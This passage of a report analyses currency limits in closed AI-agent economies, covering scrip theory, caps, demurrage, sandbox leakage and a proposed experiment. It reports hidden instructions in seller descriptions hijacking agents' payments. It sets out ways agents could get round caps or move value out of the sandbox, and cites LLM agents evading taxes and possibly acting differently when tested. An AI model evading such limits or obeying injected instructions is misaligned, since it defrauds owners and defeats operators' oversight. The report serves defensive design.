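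It is often unclear who pays for such a mistake. Wagman argues that no rule determines whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss, and suggests placing it on whoever could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. Mercury holds its customers responsible for what their agents buy, just as they are for an employee with a company card, though they keep their normal right to dispute a charge.

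## How much value must a closed system hold to be useful?

A closed economy must hold enough money for its members to trade, because they may have nothing else to spend there. The owner of an AI agent with a $500 wallet, by contrast, still has other money in the bank. A babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington had too little money and later too much.

Couples in the Capitol Hill babysitting co-op paid each other in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) describes how many couples wanted to save coupons, so they stayed home and looked for sitting jobs. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out. The economist Paul Krugman, who retold the story in Slate in 1998, explained that couples needed a reserve because they had more reasons to go out at some times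 than at others.

The co-op first tried telling members how often to go out, which did not work. It then gave new members 30 hours' worth of coupons instead of 20, but still asked for only 20 back when they left. Every couple that joined and left added ten hours' worth to the supply. At first this worked very well, because couples with a comfortable reserve went out more and gave others a chance to earn. But coupons kept accumulating, and once most couples had plenty, hardly anyone wanted to babysit.

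### Why agents stop working

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, modeled such a system mathematically. In each round, a randomly chosen agent, which can be a person or a program, needs a job done. If that agent has a credit, the agents able to do the job decide whether to volunteer, and one volunteer does it for a fixed price of one credit.

Kash and colleagues show that an agent can do nearly as well as possible with a threshold rule, volunteering only while it has fewer than *k* credits. Suppose that the agent loses *α* in utility by doing a job and gains *γ* by having one done. It will need an extra credit only after spending the ones it already has. If that takes *J* periods, and a benefit one period from now is worth a fraction *d* of the same benefit today, working is worthwhile as long as *α* is no more than the expected value of *γd^J*. For example, if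 *α* is a tenth of *γ* and the agent discounts the future by 5% a week, it will work only if it expects to need the credit within about 44 weeks.

In a large system, somebody is nearly always willing to work, so a request usually fails only because the agent making it has no credits. If a share *ζ* of agents have none, the average gain per round is (1 − *ζ*)(*γ* − *α*). Issuing more credits lowers *ζ* and so raises the average gain.

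More credits also make agents less eager to earn, and so lower their thresholds. Once the average balance exceeds what agents want to hold, they stop working, and credits become worthless because nobody accepts them. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash and prove that it happens abruptly at a critical average balance. In one of their examples, welfare rose until agents had an average of a little over ten credits each, then fell to zero. An operator should therefore keep the average balance somewhat below the critical point, especially since that point is hard to locate exactly.

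Doubling the price of a job has the same effect as halving everyone's balance. A system's usefulness therefore depends on how many jobs a balance can buy, so a system with little total value can still work well if each job is cheap. If prices could move freely, they would probably rise instead of causing a crash. But agents would then have to spend effort setting and comparing prices, and the few suppliers of a scarce service could form a cartel.

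### Hoarders, volunteers and extra identities

Hoarders keep working for credits they will never need. This has much the same effect as removing money from the system, so other agents run out more often. The operator can compensate by issuing more credits. Hoarders also prevent a crash, because they always accept payment.

Agents that work for nothing have the opposite effect. In an example with plausible figures, just over 1,145 of them would be enough to make everyone else stop working, because an agent with no credits could nearly always get free help.

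An agent with several identities is more likely to get each job, so it runs out of credits less often. The example system that crashed at a little over ten credits per agent crashed at 9.5 when a fifth of the agents each created one extra identity. The first few extra identities bring most of the benefit, so Kash and colleagues think a modest charge for each would deter most people. But the operator has to act early, because as more agents create extra identities, those without them get less work and have more reason to do the same.

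### How a cap could help, and how large it should be

A balance cap works like a threshold that the operator imposes, and a lower threshold can leave everyone better off. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), a companion paper, gives a hypothetical example in which agents could settle on a threshold of 0, 5 or 10 credits. They do best at 5, because when agents accumulate less, more credits are left for others and fewer agents run out. But 5 is unstable. If agents start to save a little more, they end up at 10, and if they save a little less, they end up at 0 and nobody works.

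A cap of 6 could in principle keep agents' balances from drifting up to 10, though it would not stop them from drifting down to zero. The operator would also have to keep the average balance well below 6, because if it issued 6 credits per agent, every account would be full and nobody could accept payment.

Kash and colleagues derive a formula for the share of an agent's requests that it can pay for. If the agent has as many chances to earn as to spend, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1). If it has *R* times as many chances to earn as to spend, the share is (*R* − *R*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *R*^(*k*+1)). The table gives some results.

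| Most credits the agent can hold | Half as many chances to earn as to spend | Equal chances | Twice as many chances to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 48% | 80% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 19 | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |

In this model, most agents lose little under a cap worth about ten ordinary purchases, and doubling the cap hardly helps them. The cap makes almost no difference to an agent that can't earn enough. But every job costs the same and takes one round, so the model leaves out the large purchases and long projects that a cap would restrict most.

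### Karma and other artificial currencies

Artificial currencies can also decide who gets to use something scarce. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies a currency called karma, which people earn by giving way to others. In one example, two self-driving cars meet at a junction. Each car secretly bids karma for its passenger, and the higher bidder goes first.

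Suppose two passengers both want to go first, and one is rushing to the airport. Waiting would cause that passenger 10 units of inconvenience and the other only 1. Tossing a coin would cause 5.5 units on average, while letting the hurried passenger go first would cause 1. With karma, people can save by giving way on ordinary days and spend their savings when they have a flight to catch. In simulations, Elokda and colleagues found that the result was close to the best possible in a wide range of settings. In their main case, the average balance was only 10 karma.

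The winner can pay the loser directly, or the system can share the payment among everyone, which is sometimes both fairer and more efficient. Either way, total karma stays the same. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the design to several resources and also keeps the average balance constant.

Elokda and colleagues suggest redistribution to remedy some of the problems that arise when people's needs differ. One option is to tax balances and share the proceeds equally among everyone. If the average balance is 10 and the tax is 10%, someone with 40 karma pays 4 and gets 1 back, while someone with nothing gets 1. Unlike demurrage that feeds a sink, this tax does not shrink the total. A balance cap is an extreme version that takes everything above a certain amount. Both narrow the differences between balances, but they also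 take karma from people who saved for something urgent by often giving way.

### Why some of these systems need large balances

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) proves that a repeated system with artificial credits can imitate any one-off system that uses real money. Over time, the loss of efficiency and the gain from lying about one's needs shrink towards zero. According to *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), one weakness is that the operator must know exactly how likely each user is to value the resource at any given amount.

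The credits also have to last the whole period, so this approach gives each agent roughly what it would be expected to spend in that time. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) similarly sets an agent's starting budget in proportion to the number of rounds.

A long budget period helps because random variation in need largely cancels out. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of urgently needing a machine in each round, and pays one credit each time it does. Over 10,000 rounds it will need about 1,000 credits, with a standard deviation of 30, or 3% of the budget. Over 100 rounds it will need about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, or 30%. If the operator replaced one budget of 1,000 credits with 100 budgets of 10 that each expired after 100 rounds, the agent would often run out in one period and let credits expire unused in another.

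Such systems can still offer some protection when users know little about each other. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (2019), by the same three researchers, considers agents that start with a stock of credits and bid in repeated auctions. Whatever the others do, an agent can secure over a long period about half of its "ideal utility", which is the most it could get while leaving the others their fair share. American food banks use a similar system to bid for donated food.

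Banerjee and Fikioris (2023) prove that when agents need a resource for several rounds at a time, as with long computing jobs, half is also the most that any system without money can guarantee to everyone.

A closed system can be useful even if people cannot save its credits. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), buyers divide credits among several items offered at the same time, and cannot save, exchange or transfer them. The system still achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible consumer surplus, which is what the items are worth to buyers minus what they pay. Buyers can show which items they want most by comparing those available now, without considering future ones. But these buyers get their credits free, and people who have to work for credits will have little reason to do so if there is nothing they want to buy before the credits lapse.

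### Saving for a purchase of 9,000 credits

Suppose an agent earns 500 credits a month and saves all of them for something that costs 9,000 and cannot be bought in parts. The table shows how long it has to save under different rules.

| Rule | Time needed | Credits earned by then | Credits lost to the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months | 9,000 | 0 |
| Demurrage of 2% a month | 23 months | 11,500 | About 2,200 |
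| Demurrage of 5% a month | 45 months | 22,500 | About 13,500 |
| Expiry after 12 months | Never | – | – |
| Balance cap of 2,000 | Never | – | – |

Demurrage of 2% a month delays the purchase by five months and adds about a quarter to its cost. At 5%, the agent still reaches 9,000 credits, but only after losing more than that to the charge. With expiry or the cap, the agent's highest possible balance is below the price, so it needs a loan or partners. Under the cap, at least five agents with full accounts would have to combine their credits to pay the 9,000, and a seller under the same cap could not accept the payment all at once.

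If the seller offered the same thing in six parts at 1,500 each, the agent could buy one every three months without reaching the cap. The size of the largest purchase that can't be split therefore matters more than the agent's yearly spending.

### What else users lose

An agent that cannot save also has little protection against bad luck. If it pays 500 credits a month for computing and loses all its customers, a balance of 2,000 lasts four months. Demurrage would allow a larger reserve, but at 2% a month, holding 6,000 credits would cost 120 a month, nearly a quarter of the agent's computing bill.

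The operator could reduce the need for reserves by giving more work to agents that are short of credits. Kash and colleagues suggest this, but warn that it might cause a crash by giving agents less reason to save. In *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019), a central planner decides which requests to allow and who does the work. With a simple decision rule, total welfare approaches the maximum. However, under such a planner, users could no longer choose their suppliers.

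Long jobs need working capital, because the supplier has to cover its costs before the customer pays. Suppose a six-month project costs 600 credits a month and brings in 5,000 at the end. An agent with 2,000 credits and no other income would run out during the fourth month. Even if it finished, the cap would prevent it from keeping most of its pay. Low caps caused a similar problem for Kenyan businesses, whose takings soon filled their M-Pesa accounts.

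Caps also weaken rewards for good work. Under a 2,000-credit cap, an agent that earns 2,000 credits a month and one that earns 500 both end up with 2,000 if they save everything. The better agent reaches the cap in a month and then has no reason to accept more jobs until it spends some credits, so customers lose their best supplier for much of the time. The market that Liu and colleagues built copies the richest agent every six rounds. A cap there could leave several agents tied for first place, and no one could tell from their balances which of them did the best work.

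Prices become less informative too. If one buyer values an hour on a fast computer at 5,000 credits and another at 2,000, under the cap neither can bid more than 2,000. The winner then has to be chosen at random, and the seller can't tell that more computers would be worth providing. Expiry can instead push prices up, because buyers may overpay with credits that are about to lapse, much as federal agencies do with leftover budgets. Sellers may respond by producing more than people want.

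### Loans, escrow and project accounts

A loan would let the agent make its 9,000-credit purchase immediately and repay 500 credits a month for 18 months, or slightly longer with interest. Kash and colleagues expect loans to improve scrip systems, because agents could still request jobs after running out of credits. But the operator would have to stop borrowers from abandoning their debts and returning under new identities.

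Loans also let lenders accumulate wealth. An agent at a 2,000-credit cap could lend 1,800 credits, then earn enough to fill its account again. After ten such loans, before any repayments, it would have 2,000 credits in its account and be owed another 18,000. If lenders could sell these debts or pay with them, the debts would be a substitute store of value, as Keynes expected of loans that a lender can call in at any time. The operator could count debts towards the cap, but an agent that had lent 1,800 credits could then hold only 200 more until the borrower repaid it, so few agents would want to lend.

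With escrow, a third party holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The agent could pay in 500 credits a month and never hold a large balance itself, but after 17 months the escrow account would hold 8,500. If the agent can cancel and get its money back, it has an uncapped savings account. A rule against refunds could make it lose everything it has paid in when its plans change, and would not stop an agent from naming its own second account as the seller.

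The operator could instead exempt accounts for approved projects. An agent with a six-month job could hold the 3,600 credits it needs for computing, separately from its ordinary balance. But an agent that claimed to have ten such projects could hold 36,000, so the operator would have to check that the projects were real and close each account when its project ended.

Restricting what the money in a project account can buy would help. If it can go only to a computing supplier, the agent can't move it directly into another account. But the agent could still buy more computing time than it needs and resell the rest, as startups do with unused AI credits.

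## Would caps or decay weaken the pressure to leak from an AI agent sandbox?

A balance cap would probably make leaving less attractive to agents that have to pay for each exit, unless their owners can avoid the cap by opening more accounts. Demurrage looks less promising because it gives agents a new reason to leave. Both judgements rest mostly on how people have behaved. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) does not test caps, decay or refreshed credits, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares leakage from an agent market with and without them.

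### What smaller balances would protect

A cap reduces how much an agent can gain from any single exit and how much a thief can steal. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", websites or messages that trick an agent into spending its owner's money.

Some agents have been easy to trick. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents ordered meals and building work from businesses' agents. Some businesses put fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. The hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a cap protects owners even when a model is fooled.

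A cap gives less protection against a wider crash. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a sandbox's permeability depends partly on its share of all economic activity. Suppose 1,000 firms buy computing and deliveries in a sandbox, each holding 5,000 credits and spending every credit once a day. A crash that wiped out their balances would cost them 5 million credits, but a week without trading would stop purchases worth 35 million. Lower balances would reduce the 5 million loss but leave the firms just as dependent on the market.

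Small balances might also reduce the pressure on the operator to open the gateway. An owner with a year's income stuck inside has much more reason to demand a way to withdraw it than one with a week's income. However, caps can also lead to demands for higher caps, as when Kenyan businesses pressed for higher M-Pesa limits because their accounts kept filling up.

Another argument for a cap is that wealth may otherwise concentrate. Tomašev and colleagues fear that rich owners will buy more capable agents, which will make them richer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a small version of this advantage. In an experiment that began in December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a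 weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

A small information advantage can quickly concentrate wealth. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had three Claude agents bet against one another for 40 rounds. All three saw the same clue, but one always saw it correctly, while the others got a false reading 10% and 25% of the time. In theory, the ratio of the best-informed agent's wealth to the second agent's should grow by a factor of about 1.38 a round, or roughly 440,000 over the game. In at least four of the five runs, the best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the money. A balance cap would have prevented that. But wealth need not concentrate nearly as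 fast among agents that sell useful work, because they can all gain, whereas in a betting market one agent's gain is always another's loss.

### How agents could get round the limits

An owner can copy an agent in seconds, give each copy an account and pool their balances without recruiting or paying anyone. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model can communicate very quickly and may have fewer conflicts with one another.

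For temporary agents, Tomašev and colleagues mention a method that derives an identity from a cryptographic key, without registering it anywhere. A program could create thousands of these identities, so a balance cap on each would hardly restrict their owner.

Copies may also all respond to a limit in the same way. In a second experiment, Qian let 20 agents choose among 16 positions. One position gave a bonus for doing what the operator wanted, and another offered the highest competing reward. In all 24 runs where the bonus was higher than that reward, every agent chose the operator's position. When the two were close, the result varied from run to run. The agents also got a small reward for staying near their neighbours, which encouraged them to crowd together. If exits work the same way, lowering a cap might have no effect until leaving stopped being profitable, and then stop nearly all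 the agents from leaving.

An agent at its cap can also build up value in other forms, most obviously computing time. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for an agent currency, argues that agents must keep buying computation because they cannot act without it. Every agent therefore has a use for prepaid computing and might accept it as payment. If the supplier also serves outside customers, agents can use the same credit to move value out of the sandbox.

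Data is even harder to limit, because an agent can sell a file and keep a copy, and the file can leave the sandbox without a payment. A good reputation brings in more income later, and an owner might sell it by selling the agent with its account. Agents can also lend their credits and hold debts owed to them instead of money.

Outside accounts make it easier for agents to leave the closed economy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes efforts to let agents use cryptocurrency and ordinary payment networks. Once two agents have outside wallets, one can use them to pay the other for work done inside the sandbox, without moving any credits across the gateway.

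Agents would probably respond to decay more consistently than the French households whose card balances shrank, because a program can check every day whether moving credits out of the sandbox would cost less than the next decay charge.

### What trading agents have done so far

Without any limit, some agents hoard money. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents worked, ran businesses and bought food, and the researchers could trace every rupee. In one set of runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, those 20 still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than agents who got nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, French households given money on an unrestricted card spent 23%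 of it within a month.

This suggests that a cap would soon restrict such agents and might reduce trade only slightly, since most of the money was idle. It does not show whether the agents would have tried to leave, because they had nowhere to take the money. The behaviour may also be specific to the model, since every outcome Regmi and colleagues measured changed when they switched to another.

Agents can also lose value without trying to take anything out. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper whose customers, mostly Anthropic employees, talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A balance cap would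 not have helped, because the shop was giving up income it had never collected.

Anthropic thinks the AI chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues want AI overseers to watch agent markets and refer only the hardest cases to people, but those overseers could share the agents' blind spots if they run on the same model.

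The closest evidence of deliberate evasion comes from a simulation in Lazebnik and Shami's *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026). Informal trade and tax evasion emerged when language models made the economic decisions and a learning program enforced the rules. *LLM Economist* (2025) also taxes simulated workers, but on their income rather than by limiting what they keep. In a simpler model, *Effects of taxes, redistribution actions and fiscal evasion on wealth inequality* (2025) found that evasion greatly weakened the effect of redistribution.

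There are also hints of barter. An agent in Anthropic's market had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle and offered to add Halloween decorations and paintings, though in the end it agreed to pay $65 in cash. *RS-SDK*, a software kit for studying how agents cooperate and compete, has a demonstration server where only bots play a game like RuneScape. Enterprise DNA's *An agent-only RuneScape server is producing real emergent economics* reports that the bots' currency lost value and barter replaced it. This account is second-hand, and if it is right, inflation would explain the barter without any cap.

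The table compares this evidence with what people have done.

| Way around a limit | Among people | Among AI agents in these trials |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or borrowed accounts | Chinese currency quotas | None reported |
| Repeated small exits | Insurance bought with many card payments | None reported |
| Barter or another currency | Rings in Diablo II | One offer of goods, and a second-hand report |
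| Evading a tax or rule | Unstamped notes in Pella | Lazebnik and Shami's simulation |
| Leaving to avoid decay | Possibly some note holders in Wörgl | None reported |
| Storing value in computing, data, reputation or debts | Resold AI credits | None reported |

The gaps in the last column are not very reassuring, because these trials mostly gave agents no reason or opportunity to do such things.

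### Which limits would work best together

The surest way to keep a currency inside the sandbox is to provide no way to cash it out. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on a problem, then earn or lose money depending on how much they contribute. The researchers want the solutions, and nobody needs to cash in the money. This arrangement suits a single organisation that runs all the agents, but separate owners would expect payment.

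If there has to be a gateway, the operator should first link every agent to its owner. The table shows how this affects an owner with 200 agents.

| Rules | Most the owner can hold | Most the owner can withdraw in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2,000 per agent | 400,000 | No limit |
| Cap of 20,000 per owner | 20,000 | No limit |
| Cap of 20,000 per owner and withdrawals of 1,000 a month | 20,000 | 12,000 |

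Long jobs would still need exempt project accounts, but any leftover money that owners withdraw from them should count towards the monthly limit.

To stop one person from posing as many owners, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, such as an iris scan or confirmation by people the system already trusts. Companies would need a different check, and people could still lend their identities, as Chinese savers did. The operator could make borrowed identities less useful by also limiting how much each outside bank account may receive, as Jagex limited what each RuneScape player could gain from unequal trades.

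Privacy can conflict with these checks. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. One purpose is to prevent observers from linking an agent's transactions, but that would also make it harder to notice an owner splitting money between accounts. Owners might be able to use the same technique to prove that their total is under the cap without revealing it, but the proof would have to cover all their accounts.

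Tomašev and colleagues argue that layers of defence work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. A cap per owner and a withdrawal limit per owner both fail if someone creates fake owners. The operator therefore needs at least one limit that does not depend on identity, such as a daily maximum on total withdrawals from the sandbox. Fake accounts could not exceed that maximum, though they could use it up before honest owners could withdraw. A person could also review unusually large transfers.

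Demurrage adds little to this combination. The cap already limits hoards, and a charge would mainly punish agents that save for large purchases.

### An experiment with and without a cap

To measure leakage, researchers would have to give agents something to gain outside the sandbox and several ways to get it. Each simulated market could have 20 owners with five agents each. The agents would earn credits for tasks, hire one another and try to make as much outside money as possible for their owners. The outside money would be simulated, so a successful escape would do no harm.

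The market would contain an official gateway, a broker who buys credits for outside money, and a supplier whose computing vouchers work both inside and outside the sandbox. Agents could open extra accounts for a small fee. The rules would forbid the unofficial exits, but the software would not block them. Some owners would tell their agents to obey the rules and others would not mention them, as real owners might.

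The researchers would randomly assign each market one of six arrangements:

- no limit
- a cap per account
- a cap per owner
- demurrage of 2% a month
- a withdrawal limit per owner
- a cap and a withdrawal limit per owner

A test of each arrangement would use two kinds of broker, one who charges a fixed fee for every exit and one who charges it only for the first. If the threshold model is right, a cap per owner should reduce leakage much more with the first broker than with the second. A cap per account should reduce it only slightly with either, unless extra accounts are expensive.

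The main measure of leakage would be the value that leaves by unofficial routes, divided by the value of completed tasks. Suppose agents in a market without a cap complete work worth 1 million credits and leak 100,000. With a cap, they complete work worth 700,000 and leak 70,000. Leakage is 10% in both cases, so the cap has only made the market smaller. The researchers should also record vouchers and debts that agents still hold at the end, since value stored there could leave later. To detect data leaks, they could plant marked files and count the copies that turn up outside the sandbox.

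Regmi and colleagues kept such accounts by checking every change in an agent's balance against its transactions. Their results also suggest that a short trial could mislead, since the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.964 after two simulated weeks but 0.832 after twelve. To see an effect within two weeks, researchers could set the cap low enough that an agent that saves everything reaches it in a few days.

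Agents in the same market influence one another, so the sample size is the number of markets. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16*σ*²/*δ*² markets, where *σ* is the standard deviation of leakage between markets and *δ* is the difference to detect. If *σ* is 4 percentage points, detecting a fall in leakage from 10% to 7% takes about 29 markets per group, or roughly 350 for all twelve groups.

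The Pokhara runs used an average of 236 million tokens each. At the average price per token in Qian's experiment, 350 runs of that size would cost about $600,000. Smaller markets or an open model on the researchers' own computers would cost much less. Reusing the same tasks under every rule, as Anthropic reused the same belongings, would reduce the number of runs needed. The researchers should still repeat the main comparison with a second model.

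Simulated owners may be less inventive than real ones, and agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots with a limited purpose, such as managing a university campus's energy use. Such a pilot could try the most successful rule with real owners, starting with sums they can afford to lose.
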